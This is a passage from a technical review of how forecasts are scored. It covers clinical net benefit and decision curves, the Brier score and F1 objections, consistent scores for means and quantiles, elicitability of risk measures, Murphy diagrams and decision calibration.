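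This is a strange way to choose the users, because a forecast of a disease's likelihood carries no information about how bad it would be to miss the disease. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls the resulting distribution of cost ratios undesirable.

Ranking measures make more sense when places are limited. If a hospital has K intensive-care beds and will fill them all, each extra correct choice removes one false alarm and one miss. The regrets of those two errors add to 1 at any cost ratio, so the best model is the one that puts the most genuine cases in the top K. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC when K varies or is not yet known.

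Their survey of 2,610 papers, done with a language model, suggests that researchers seldom choose measures this way. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% of those at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, used accuracy, as did 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% used AUC and 33.6% used accuracy. Proper scores appeared in fewer than 15% of the papers.

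The figures for accuracy and AUC are fairly reliable, since checks with a stronger language model and a few by hand agreed with them. The figure for proper scores is less reliable. The language model was instructed to look for the Brier score and for measures of cost and benefit, but the list of names it could use in its summary included none of them, so its count may be too low.

### Net benefit and decision curves

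Medical researchers have a measure that uses the patient's own cost ratio. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, counts the sick patients whom a test or model correctly identifies and subtracts a penalty for each healthy patient it flags:

net benefit = [true positives − false positives × c/(1 − c)] / number of patients.

In medicine, c is called the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a patient would accept the treatment. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The penalty for each unnecessary biopsy is then 0.1/0.9, so nine of them cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer.

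Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a possible sign of prostate cancer. One in ten of these men has a dangerous cancer. The test detects 40% of these cancers and clears 90% of the other men. Out of 1,000 men, it detects 40 cancers and flags 90 men without one. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is (40 − 90/9)/1,000 = 0.03. This is as good as finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

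| Net benefit | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy men who test positive | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| Biopsy everyone | 0.053 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these values across a range of thresholds. The test is the best of the three policies for thresholds between about 7% and 31%. A man worried enough about cancer to accept a biopsy at a 5% risk should skip the test and have the biopsy. Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at 20% because they consider it unreasonable for anyone to demand a higher risk of dangerous cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

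Net benefit is regret in different units. If π is the share of patients with the disease,

net benefit = π − (average regret) / (1 − c).

At a threshold of 10%, the test's 90 false alarms and 60 misses give an average regret of (90 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.9)/1,000 = 0.063. Subtracting 0.063/0.9 from 0.1 again gives 0.03. The two measures therefore rank models identically at any single threshold.

Net benefit and the protection problem can give different results when averaged over several thresholds. Net benefit counts each detected cancer as 1 at every threshold, whereas in the protection problem a detected case is worth 1 − c, because treatment incurs a loss of c. Adding up net benefits from different thresholds therefore mixes units. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) concludes that the area under a decision curve has no meaningful interpretation.

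Researchers also use decision curves for machine-learning classifiers. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* tests a classifier on 569 samples and interprets the curve only for thresholds between 5% and 30%, a range fixed in advance. At 5%, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral to an expert, and at 30%, about 2.3 times as much. Over most of this range, the classifier had a higher net benefit than referring every sample or none.

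### The clinical objection to the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that the score can rank the wrong test higher. In their main example, 20% of patients have a condition that is fatal if missed but easy to cure with a fairly harmless treatment. A sensitive test detects 95% of sick patients and clears 50% of healthy ones, while a specific test detects 50% and clears 95%. Doctors would clearly want the sensitive test.

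| | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 |

These Brier scores count a positive result as a forecast of 1 and a negative result as 0. Assel and colleagues also used the actual frequency of disease among patients with each result as the forecast, but the specific test still scored better (0.117 against 0.139). They found a similar problem with two miscalibrated models. The model that underestimated risk had a better Brier score than the model that overestimated it (0.154 against 0.171), but a lower net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.148 against 0.158).

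Their explanation is that the Brier score depends on how common the disease is. When most patients are healthy, false alarms among them can dominate the score. The mixture theorem gives a more exact explanation. The sensitive test has lower regret at cost ratios below 0.2 and the specific test does above 0.2, but the Brier score gives four-fifths of its weight to ratios above 0.2. A clinician using those ratios would leave a patient with a 20% risk of a fatal but curable disease untreated. Flores and colleagues understand the objection as a complaint about averaging over cost ratios that no clinician would consider plausible.

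Assel and colleagues use the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building models, and object only to using it to decide which test or model doctors should adopt. They accept that net benefit depends on a subjective range of thresholds, but argue that nobody can act on a predicted risk without some view of how bad each mistake is.

In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2026) defends the score as a measure of how close forecasts are to the true risks, but recommends that researchers also report calibration and clinical usefulness. He repeats an example in which a patient's true risk is 10%. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1, slightly better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%. But if the patient would want treatment at a 5% risk, the right decision is to treat, and only the forecast of 25% leads to it.

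The F1 score has the same problem as the Brier score, as Assel and Vickers (2025) argue in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*. This popular measure combines the share of positive verdicts that are correct with the share of real cases found. In their cancer example, a more specific test had the highest F1 score, while the most sensitive test had the highest net benefit.

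### Averaging over a plausible interval

The reply from Flores and colleagues is to keep the average but restrict it to plausible cost ratios, say from a to b. The calculation first moves any forecast outside this interval to the nearer end. If p* is the forecast after this step, the average regret is

event happens: [(1 − p*)² − (1 − b)²] / (2(b − a))
event does not happen: [p*² − a²] / (2(b − a)).

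These are the same integrals as for the Brier score, with new limits. The 2 in the denominator is again missing from the published theorem.

For an interval from 5% to 20% and a forecast of 12%, the average regret is (0.88² − 0.80²)/0.30 = 0.448 if the patient turns out to have the disease. As a check, 53% of the cost ratios in the interval are above 12%, and users with those ratios would have left the patient untreated, with an average regret of 0.84. Multiplying the two also gives 0.448. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the average regret is (0.12² − 0.05²)/0.30 = 0.040.

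The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasts of 30% and 90% both move to 20% and get the same score, because every user in the interval would respond to them the same way.

In the example from Assel and colleagues, the sensitive test now does better than the specific one, with an average regret between 5% and 20% of 0.059 against 0.093. Treating everyone has an average regret of 0.100, slightly worse than the specific test, even though its net benefit is much higher at 5%. Treating everyone is the better of those two policies only below a cost ratio of about 12%, so their ranking can depend on the interval chosen. If the interval ran from 5% to 10% instead, treating everyone would have the lower average regret, 0.060 against 0.096 for the specific test.

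Hand and others have proposed smooth weightings that peak at a likely cost ratio. Flores and colleagues argue that doctors can name the lowest and highest plausible thresholds more easily than they can say how spread out such a weighting should be. They recommend net benefit when the threshold is known and the bounded average when it is uncertain.

Flores and colleagues tested the bounded score on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors can prescribe the drug tamoxifen to prevent the disease, but guidelines differ on whether the risk must be 1.66%, 2% or 3% to justify it. One model, which the researchers trained to be most precise around 2%, had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the other three (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its bounded score between 1.66% and 3% was 18% better. It kept its lead when they moved the ends of the interval moderately, but lost it as the interval widened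 towards the full range.

The bounded average still assumes that a missed case is equally bad for every user and that protection causes the same loss whether or not the event would have happened. A treatment that harms healthy patients more than sick ones would need a different table of losses.

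## Which score fits a forecast given as a single number?

The score has to match the kind of number the user wants. A forecaster who has to reduce a distribution to one number could report its mean, its median or a high percentile, and each has its own family of suitable scores. If the request doesn't specify which to report, the number that scores best may be useful to nobody.

### One belief, several best reports

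Suppose a shop wants a forecast of next month's demand for a new product, in thousands of units. The forecaster believes that demand has a lognormal distribution with parameters 0 and 1, which means that its natural logarithm has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Demand will probably be low but could be very high. The best single number depends on the score:

| Score | Best report | Value |
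|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | 1.65 |
| Absolute error | median | 1.00 |
| Absolute percentage error (absolute error divided by the outcome) | median after weighting each outcome y by 1/y | 0.37 |
| Relative error (absolute error divided by the forecast) | median after weighting each outcome y by y | 2.72 |

For squared error, write m for the mean. Then

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − m)² + variance of Y.

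As with the Brier score, the forecaster controls only the first term, so the best report is x = m. For this distribution, m = e^(1/2) ≈ 1.65.

Raising the report x slightly increases the absolute error if the outcome is below x and reduces it by the same amount if the outcome is above x. The slope of the expected absolute error is therefore P(Y < x) − P(Y > x), which is zero at the median. The logarithm of demand is equally likely to be above or below 0, so median demand is e^0 = 1.

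The same argument works for absolute percentage error, except that each outcome now counts in proportion to 1/y. The best report is the median of a new distribution, whose density is proportional to the old density divided by y. In terms of z = ln y, the old density is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and dividing by y multiplies this by e^(−z). Since

−z²/2 − z = −(z + 1)²/2 + 1/2,

the result is a normal curve centred at −1 instead of 0. The best report is therefore e^(−1) = 0.37.

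The forecaster believes demand has an 84% chance of exceeding 0.37. Percentage error favours low reports because a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. The measure is popular despite this bias. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) lists three surveys of businesses and organisations from 1995 to 2007 in which 44% to 52% of respondents used it.

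### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset to show how badly a mismatched score can rank forecasters. Each value was the square of a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance that changed from day to day. The long-run average value was 1.

Three forecasters competed. The statistician knew the process and reported each day's true mean. The optimist reported 5 every day, and the pessimist reported 0.05. Gneiting then added "Mr. Bayes", who had the statistician's knowledge but also knew the score in advance and reported the best number for it. Lower scores are better:

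| | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error (1 = 100%) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three, the statistician did best only on squared error. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician and a far lower percentage error, and the optimist had the lowest relative error. Mr. Bayes reported the mean for squared error, 0.455 times the mean for absolute error and 2.366 times the mean for relative error. For percentage error he reported 0.0000000001 every day. The asset's value was often very close to zero, so any forecast of a normal size sometimes had an enormous percentage error. His near-zero forecast therefore had by far the best percentage error,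 although it contained no information about the asset.

Gneiting concludes that a request for a single number must name either the score or the functional, meaning the feature of the distribution that the forecaster should report, such as the mean, the median or the 90th percentile. A forecaster who knows the score can work out the best number to report. If the request names a functional instead, the evaluator has to use a score that fits it.

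*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) describes how the Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for a daily maximum temperature without saying which number it wanted or how it would be scored. A team had to choose a score later, when the Bureau compared its forecasters with an automated system. The team wanted five errors of 1°C to count as better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. It also wanted an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast to count as better than errors of 8°C and 4°C, because the public would regard 8°C and 9°C as about equally bad.

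Absolute error puts the first pair in the wrong order (averages of 1 and 0.8), and squared error does the same for the second (40.5 and 40). The team chose Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a limit, here 3°C, and linear beyond it. It puts both pairs in the right order, with averages of 0.5 and 1.5 for the first and 11.25 and 13.5 for the second. The best forecast to report under Huber loss is a compromise between the median and the mean.

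### Consistent scores for means, quantiles and expectiles

A scoring function S(x, y) gives a number to a report x when the outcome is y. It is consistent for a functional T if, for a forecaster with any belief F, reporting T(F) has the best expected score:

E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every x, with Y drawn from F.

A score S is strictly consistent for a functional T if, when the outcome y is drawn from a distribution F, no other report does as well in expectation as T(F). A functional is elicitable if at least one score is strictly consistent for it. If S is consistent for T, then S(T(F), y) is a proper score for the whole distribution F, because choosing a number to report is itself a decision and the earlier argument about turning decisions into scores applies.

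Many different scores can be consistent for the same functional. For the mean, they are the Bregman functions,

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function, one that never falls below its tangent lines. The score is the gap, at the outcome, between φ and the tangent at the report. If m is the mean, then

E[S(x, Y)] − E[S(m, Y)] = φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x) = S(x, m),

which is never negative, so no report beats m. If φ is strictly convex and the expected values of Y and φ(Y) are finite, m is the only best report.

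Conversely, Savage proved in 1971 that every consistent score for the mean has this form. Gneiting states this result for scores that are never negative, are zero when x = y, and change smoothly with x, except perhaps at x = y. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. For positive quantities, φ(t) = −ln t gives y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, a score called QLIKE that economists use for volatility forecasts. The probability of a yes-or-no event is the mean of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so proper scores for such events are also Bregman functions.

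The α-quantile is the value that the outcome falls below with probability α. The median is the 0.5-quantile, for instance. Under the same conditions, the consistent scores are the generalized piecewise linear functions,

S(x, y) = (1 − α)(g(x) − g(y)) if y ≤ x
S(x, y) = α(g(y) − g(x)) if y > x,

where g never decreases. If F(x) is the probability of an outcome of at most x, the slope of the expected score is g′(x)(F(x) − α). It is negative below the quantile and positive above it when g is strictly increasing, and the score is then strictly consistent as long as the expected value of g(Y) is finite. With α = 1/2, choosing g(t) = t gives half the absolute error, and g(t) = ln t gives half the absolute difference between the logarithms. Both are scores for the median.

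Expectiles are less familiar. The τ-expectile is the number x that balances the expected amounts by which the outcome lands above and below it, with weights τ and 1 − τ:

τ E[max(Y − x, 0)] = (1 − τ) E[max(x − Y, 0)].

The consistent scores for the τ-expectile are the Bregman functions multiplied by τ if the outcome y is greater than the forecast x, and by 1 − τ if y ≤ x. When τ = 1/2, the two weights are equal and the expectile is the mean.

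Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, found a use for expectiles in investment decisions. An investor who pays no tax should buy a project if its mean revenue is higher than its price. But if the state takes half of any profit and gives no relief for losses, the investor should compare the price with the 1/3-expectile of revenue instead. Suppose a project returns either 0 or 12 with equal probability. Its mean is 6 and its 1/3-expectile is 4. At a price of 4, the investor either loses 4 or gains 8 and keeps 4 after tax, so the investment breaks even on average.

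### How much to stock

The simplest quantile score, with g(t) = t, is the decision loss in a common business problem. A shop orders x units before it knows the demand y. Each unit of unmet demand costs it u in lost profit, and each unsold unit costs it o:

L(x, y) = u(y − x) if y > x
L(x, y) = o(x − y) if y ≤ x.

Ordering one more unit saves u if demand is higher than x, which has a probability of 1 − F(x), and costs o otherwise. Adding units is worthwhile as long as u(1 − F(x)) is more than oF(x). The best order is therefore the point where the two are equal,

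F(x) = u/(u + o),

which is the u/(u + o)-quantile of demand.

If the shop loses $4 on each missed sale and $1 on each unsold unit, it should order the 0.8-quantile. For the lognormal demand described above, this is e^0.84 = 2.32, or 2,320 units. The table compares this order with three of the other reports:

| Order | Units | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8-quantile | 2,320 | $2,990 |
| Mean | 1,650 | $3,160 |
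| Median | 1,000 | $3,790 |
| Best report under absolute percentage error | 370 | $5,230 |

A shop that scores its forecaster by absolute percentage error and orders whatever the forecaster reports has an expected loss 75% higher than necessary. The shop's own loss is the fitting score. Dividing it by u + o = 5 gives the quantile score with α = 0.8.

Deciding whether to stock each unit is also a small protection problem, with a cost ratio of 0.2. For example, the shop should stock the thousandth unit if the probability that demand reaches 1,000 is above 0.2.

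When a forecaster reports several percentiles, as the language models did in the Freeciv study, the evaluator can give each one a quantile score and add up the scores. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) prove in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that, under fairly general conditions, every strictly consistent score for a set of quantiles is such a sum. Averaging the simplest quantile score over all levels from 0 to 1 gives half the CRPS.

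### Features that no score can elicit

Some functionals have no strictly consistent score. In 1985, Osband found a way to identify many of them. An elicitable functional must have convex level sets, which means that if it has the same value t for two distributions, it also has the value t for any mixture of them. An outcome from a mixture is generated by picking one of the distributions at random and then drawing from it.

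Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, gives a short proof. Let S be a strictly consistent score, and let t be the value of the functional for both F₀ and F₁. In a mixture that picks F₁ with probability p, any other report x satisfies

E[S(t, Y)] = (1 − p)E₀[S(t, Y)] + pE₁[S(t, Y)]
< (1 − p)E₀[S(x, Y)] + pE₁[S(x, Y)] = E[S(x, Y)],

where E₀ and E₁ are expected values under F₀ and F₁. The report t is therefore the only best report for the mixture too. Put simply, if a forecaster would report t whichever distribution chance picks, then t is also the best report before the forecaster knows which one it is.

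Variance fails this test. A quantity certain to be 0 has a variance of 0, and so does a quantity certain to be 1. If a fair coin toss decides whether the quantity is 0 or 1, its variance is 1/4. Variance can also fail the test for smooth distributions. Two normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 can each have a variance of 1, but an equal mixture of them then has a variance of 2.

Expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk, is also not elicitable. Banks have long used Value at Risk, a quantile of their losses, such as the loss they exceed only 10% of the time. Value at Risk is elicitable, but it ignores how large the losses beyond that point are. Expected shortfall accounts for their size because it is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. When Ziegel wrote, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was considering whether regulators should switch from Value at Risk to expected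 shortfall.

Suppose one portfolio is certain to lose $4 million, while another has a 5% chance of losing $8 million and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an expected shortfall of $4 million at the 10% level, because the second portfolio loses $8 million in half of its worst 10% of cases and nothing in the other half. If a coin toss decides between the portfolios, there is a 2.5% chance of losing $8 million and a 50% chance of losing $4 million. The worst 10% of cases are then the 2.5% that lose $8 million and another 7.5% that lose $4 million, so the average loss is $5 million. Gneiting suggests that the lack of a consistent score may partly explain why so little research had been done on evaluating expected shortfall forecasts.

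Ziegel looked for a replacement among coherent risk measures, which have several properties that regulators value. One is that the risk of two combined portfolios is never larger than the sum of their separate risks. Expected shortfall is coherent, but Value at Risk is not. Of the coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, just certain expectiles, including the mean, are elicitable.

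The mode, or most likely value, is harder to score. If there are only a few possible outcomes, scoring by accuracy, with 0 for a correct report and 1 for an incorrect one, is strictly consistent for the mode. But with a continuous quantity such as temperature, an exact match has probability zero, so every report gets the same expected score.

If an evaluator counts any report within a distance c of the outcome as correct, the best report is the midpoint of the most likely interval of width 2c. This midpoint can change with c, and it approaches the mode only as c shrinks. Gneiting discusses a proposal from survival research to count a predicted lifetime as correct if it is within a factor of two of the actual one. For the lognormal distribution above, the best report under this score is the median, 1.00, while the mode is 0.37.

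Osband's condition does not rule out the mode, since mixing two densities that both peak at t produces another density that peaks at t. Gneiting left open whether the mode is elicitable, and Heinrich proved in 2014 that it is not for continuous distributions with a single peak. So the condition is necessary but not sufficient in general, though it is sufficient for single-number functionals that vary continuously with the distribution.

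### Reporting two quantities together

A forecaster who reports the variance along with the mean can receive a strictly consistent score for the pair. If the reported mean is a and the reported variance is v, together they imply that the expected value of Y² is v + a². An evaluator can therefore use the score

S(a, v; y) = (a − y)² + (v + a² − y²)².

The expected value of the first term is lowest when a is the true mean, and that of the second is lowest when v + a² is the true expected value of Y². Only the true mean and variance minimize both expected values. Squaring y² makes this version unsuitable for distributions with very heavy tails, but Fissler and Ziegel give another version that needs only a finite variance.

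Fissler and Ziegel also prove that expected shortfall is elicitable together with Value at Risk. This disproved a conjecture that such a rescue was possible only when, as with the variance, a one-to-one formula links the pair to functionals that are elicitable separately. A simple score from their family, rewritten for losses, is

S(q, s; y) = e^(−s) × [q + max(y − q, 0)/α − s − 1],

where q is the reported Value at Risk, s is the reported expected shortfall and α is the share of worst cases, such as 0.1.

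To see why it works, we can start with the first two terms in the bracket, q + max(y − q, 0)/α. The slope of their expected value in q is 1 − P(Y > q)/α. This is zero when the loss exceeds q with probability α, so the best q is the true Value at Risk. Their expected value is then q plus the average excess over q in the worst cases, which is the true expected shortfall (ES). With this q, the expected score is e^(−s)(ES − s − 1). Its slope in s is e^(−s)(s − ES), so the best s is ES.

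The variance is the lowest expected squared error that any single report can achieve, and expected shortfall is the lowest expected value of the two terms above. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that, because each is a minimum of this kind, each is elicitable together with the report that achieves the minimum.

Reporting the two measures as a pair also removes the earlier counterexamples. The two portfolios have the same expected shortfall, but their Values at Risk are $4 million and 0, so their correct reports now differ. But an evaluator can compare only whole pairs, so a bank with the better forecast of expected shortfall can still get the worse score if its Value at Risk forecast is far enough off.

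### When two consistent scores disagree

All strictly consistent scores for a functional have the same best report, but they can rank imperfect reports differently. The lognormal distribution above has a mean of 1.65. Suppose forecaster A reports a mean of 1.00 and forecaster B reports 2.40. The identity for Bregman functions gives the amount by which each expected score is worse than that of the true mean:

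| | A reports 1.00 | B reports 2.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| QLIKE | 0.149 | 0.062 |

A is better by squared error and B is better by QLIKE, which can happen because one report is too low and the other too high. If both erred in the same direction, no consistent score for the mean would favour the report further from it. But two forecasters who always err in the same direction may each be closer on some days, and two scores can weigh those days differently.

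Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that every consistent score ranks two forecasters the same way if both use correct models without estimation error and one has all the information the other has. Real forecasters rarely meet these conditions.

The choice of score also affects models trained with it. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, study models that are too simple to fit the data exactly. A Poisson model of counts, for example, forces the variance to equal the mean. If the counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 6, fitting the mean alone gives an estimated variance of 2, while fitting only the expected squared count gives 2.7. In their simulations, which combined scores for several such quantities, the best estimate of the target often came from giving one of the scores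 no weight.

Ehm and colleagues explain these disagreements by breaking each score down into simple decisions, much as the earlier theorem did for yes-or-no events. Suppose an investor can pay θ for a project with revenue y, and invests if the forecast x is higher than θ. The investor's regret, measured against perfect foresight, is the difference between y and θ if θ lies between x and y, and zero otherwise. Every consistent score for the mean is a weighted total of these regrets over all possible prices θ, with weight φ″(θ) at each price.

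Squared error gives every price the same weight, but QLIKE weights each price θ by 1/θ², so low prices matter much more. A's low report leads investors to reject good projects at prices between 1.00 and 1.65, while B's high report leads them to accept bad ones at prices between 1.65 and 2.40. QLIKE penalizes A's mistakes more because they happen at lower prices. For quantiles, the simple decisions are like the individual units in the stocking problem, and the function g sets each unit's weight.

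A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average regret as a curve against θ. Ehm and colleagues named it after Allan Murphy, who had drawn similar diagrams for yes-or-no events. A forecaster whose curve is never above another's is at least as good under every consistent score. If the curves cross, the better forecaster depends on how the score weights the thresholds. In the example, A has the higher curve between 1.00 and 1.65, and B has the higher one between 1.65 and 2.40. With real data, an evaluator needs to check only a finite number of thresholds, because the curves can change direction or jump only at the forecasts and outcomes.

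Ehm and colleagues compared forecasts of American inflation from a survey of professional forecasters and a survey of consumers over 129 quarters from 1982 to 2014. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers did better at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts were closer during the higher inflation before 1992. But the 95% confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold, so the data do not establish that either survey was better at any of them.

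The professionals' recession probabilities gave a clearer result. Over 186 quarters, they had lower average regret than a statistical model based on interest rates at every cost ratio, although the confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at low ratios. The professionals also had news from the current quarter, which the model did not use.

Complete dominance may be uncommon. In an artificial data set of ten people forecasting 21 events, Ehm and colleagues found it in only 3 of the 45 pairs of forecasters. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the method to forecasts of Value at Risk and expected shortfall, for a group of scores that emphasise expected shortfall.

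Patton advises naming one specific loss function in advance, because naming only a functional leaves too many scores to choose from. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, likewise recommend that decision makers who know the loss they incur from forecast errors use that loss as the score. Ehm and colleagues agree that forecasters should know the score beforehand, especially if their pay depends on it. They recommend Murphy diagrams when nobody can name a single loss, as with a national weather service whose forecasts have many kinds of users, or a company that keeps its costs confidential.

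## What can be promised to users whose decisions are unknown?

A Murphy diagram compares two forecasters after the outcomes are known, but the provider of a general-purpose model needs a promise it can make beforehand, often to users it will never meet. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that supplies one skin-disease model to many hospitals. The hospitals have different losses because they offer different treatments, and a hospital's losses can change when a new treatment arrives.

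A good score cannot serve as that promise, because a forecaster with a good score can still be worse for some users than a constant forecast. Suppose frost comes on 50 of 100 nights, and a forecaster who always reports 0 or 1 is right on 80% of the frosty nights and 80% of the others. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 from reporting the base rate (the event's overall frequency, here 0.5) every night. A farmer with c = 0.1 who follows the 0-or-1 forecasts pays 5 to cover the plants on 50 nights and loses 10 crops, for a total loss of 15. With a constant forecast of 0.5, the same farmer covers the plants every night, for a total loss of 10.

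This example is adapted from *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023). *U-Calibration* proves that, for any bounded proper score, a forecaster can match the base rate on that score and still leave some user clearly worse off than the base rate would.

### Taking forecasts at face value

Calibration does support a promise to everyone. Take all the nights on which a calibrated forecaster reports p. Frost comes on a share p of them, so a farmer who takes action a on all these nights has an average loss of

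p × L(a, frost) + (1 − p) × L(a, no frost).

This is the expected loss the farmer would have calculated from the report, so the action that looks best from the report is the best one. The argument holds for every value of p and every loss, so no user can gain by reading the reports differently.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, also prove the converse, that forecasts must be calibrated if best-responding to them is optimal for every possible user. If frost follows reports of 0.6 only 40% of the time, for example, the dial user from earlier, whose loss is the Brier score, would lower their average loss by (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04 by setting the dial to 0.4 rather than 0.6.

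Real forecasts are only roughly calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the event happens when that probability is stated. If a user's losses lie between 0 and 1, the avoidable loss from taking the forecasts at face value averages at most twice the ECE per decision. The 0-or-1 forecaster has an ECE of 0.2, so the bound is 0.4, while the farmer's avoidable loss was 0.05 per night.

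### Calibrated but uninformative

Like the constant rain forecast in Brier's example, a constant 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A standard decomposition separates the two qualities, and Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, state it for every proper score, measured from the score of a perfect forecast:

score = calibration part + refinement part.

The refinement part is the score the forecaster would get by replacing each report with the observed frequency of frost after that report. The calibration part is the rest of the score. Frost follows 80% of the 0-or-1 forecaster's reports of 1 and 20% of its reports of 0, so its Brier score of 0.20 is the sum of 0.2² = 0.04 for calibration and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for refinement. The constant forecast scores 0 for calibration and 0.25 for refinement.

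The 0-or-1 forecaster therefore has useful information but expresses it with too much confidence. Replacing reports of 1 and 0 with 0.8 and 0.2 removes the harm. The farmer with c = 0.1 goes back to covering the plants every night, and a farmer with c = 0.3 loses 25 crops over the 100 nights, compared with 30 under the constant forecast.

Foster and Hart use the word "calibeating" for doing this as the forecasts arrive, before anyone knows the final frequencies. A new forecaster calibeats a reference forecaster if its long-run score is no worse than the refinement part of the reference's score. A simple method works for the Brier score. Whenever the reference reports 1, the new forecaster states how often the event has followed the reference's earlier reports of 1.

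Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is calibrated under every bounded proper score, but that calibeating under the Brier score does not guarantee calibeating under the others. An example with two calibrated forecasters shows why. Frost again comes on half of all nights. Forecaster C reports 0.2 on half the nights and 0.8 on the rest, while D reports 0 on 20% of nights and 0.625 on the rest. C has the better Brier score, 0.16 against D's 0.1875, but the farmer with c = 0.1 does better with D. Using C's forecasts, the farmer covers the plants every night, at a cost of 0.1 per night, while using D's, the farmer can safely skip a fifth of the nights, which lowers the average cost to 0.08.

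The remedy is to sort past cases jointly by the reference's report and the new forecaster's own report, and calibeat this finer sorting. Foster and Hart call this complete calibeating. In the long run, any user with a bounded loss who best-responds to the new forecasts then does at least as well as with the reference forecasts. A company replacing an old model could use this method to avoid making any customer worse off.

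### Decision calibration

Full calibration is much harder when there are many possible outcomes. For example, a model for seven skin conditions gives each image a list of seven probabilities. It is fully calibrated if, among all images with the same list, the conditions occur with exactly the listed frequencies. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so most lists are too rare to check.

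Common shortcuts check calibration only for the most likely outcome, or for each outcome separately. Kleinberg and colleagues show how the second can fail, using an example with three outcomes and forecasts that are perfectly calibrated for each one separately. The user chooses between an action that yields 3, 6 or 5, depending on the outcome, and one that yields 5, 3 or 0. In a ninth of the cases, the forecast gives the outcomes probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the second outcome always follows. The forecast makes the second action look better (an expected 4.33 against 4), so the user gets 3 instead of 6. In all other cases the forecasts lead to the first action, so the user would do better ignoring them and always taking that action.

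Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, asks for less than full calibration but starts from the users' losses. The provider chooses a set of losses. Let δ be any rule that turns forecasts into actions and is the best response for some loss in the set. The model is decision-calibrated if, for every such rule and every loss L in the set with the same actions,

E[L(δ(p), Ŷ)] = E[L(δ(p), Y)],

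where p is the forecast, Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast and Y is the real outcome. This is the match between expected and actual cost that Raeth and Ludwig measured for weather forecasts, now required for a whole set of losses and decision rules.

Users can therefore plan for their losses in advance, which matters to a hospital that may never learn what happened to some of its patients. They also have no reason to act as if they had another user's losses, because the forecasts correctly estimate the loss from either user's best response, and a user's own is estimated to be at least as good for them. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that approximate decision calibration also limits what a user could gain by replacing one action with another every time they would take it, although the bound loosens as the number of actions grows. These guarantees are for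 averages over many cases, so a hospital cannot make the same promise to an individual patient.

The saving comes from the small number of actions. A user with K actions divides all possible forecasts into K regions, one for each best response. Within a region the action is fixed, so only the average gap between forecasts and outcomes affects the user's loss. An evaluator therefore checks K averages for each user instead of one for every possible list of probabilities. There are infinitely many users, but their regions all have flat boundaries because an expected loss is a weighted sum of the probabilities. This keeps the family of regions simple enough that the data needed grow only polynomially with K and the number of classes. For yes-or-no events, the exact definition offers no such saving, since two-action users with every possible threshold already require full calibration.

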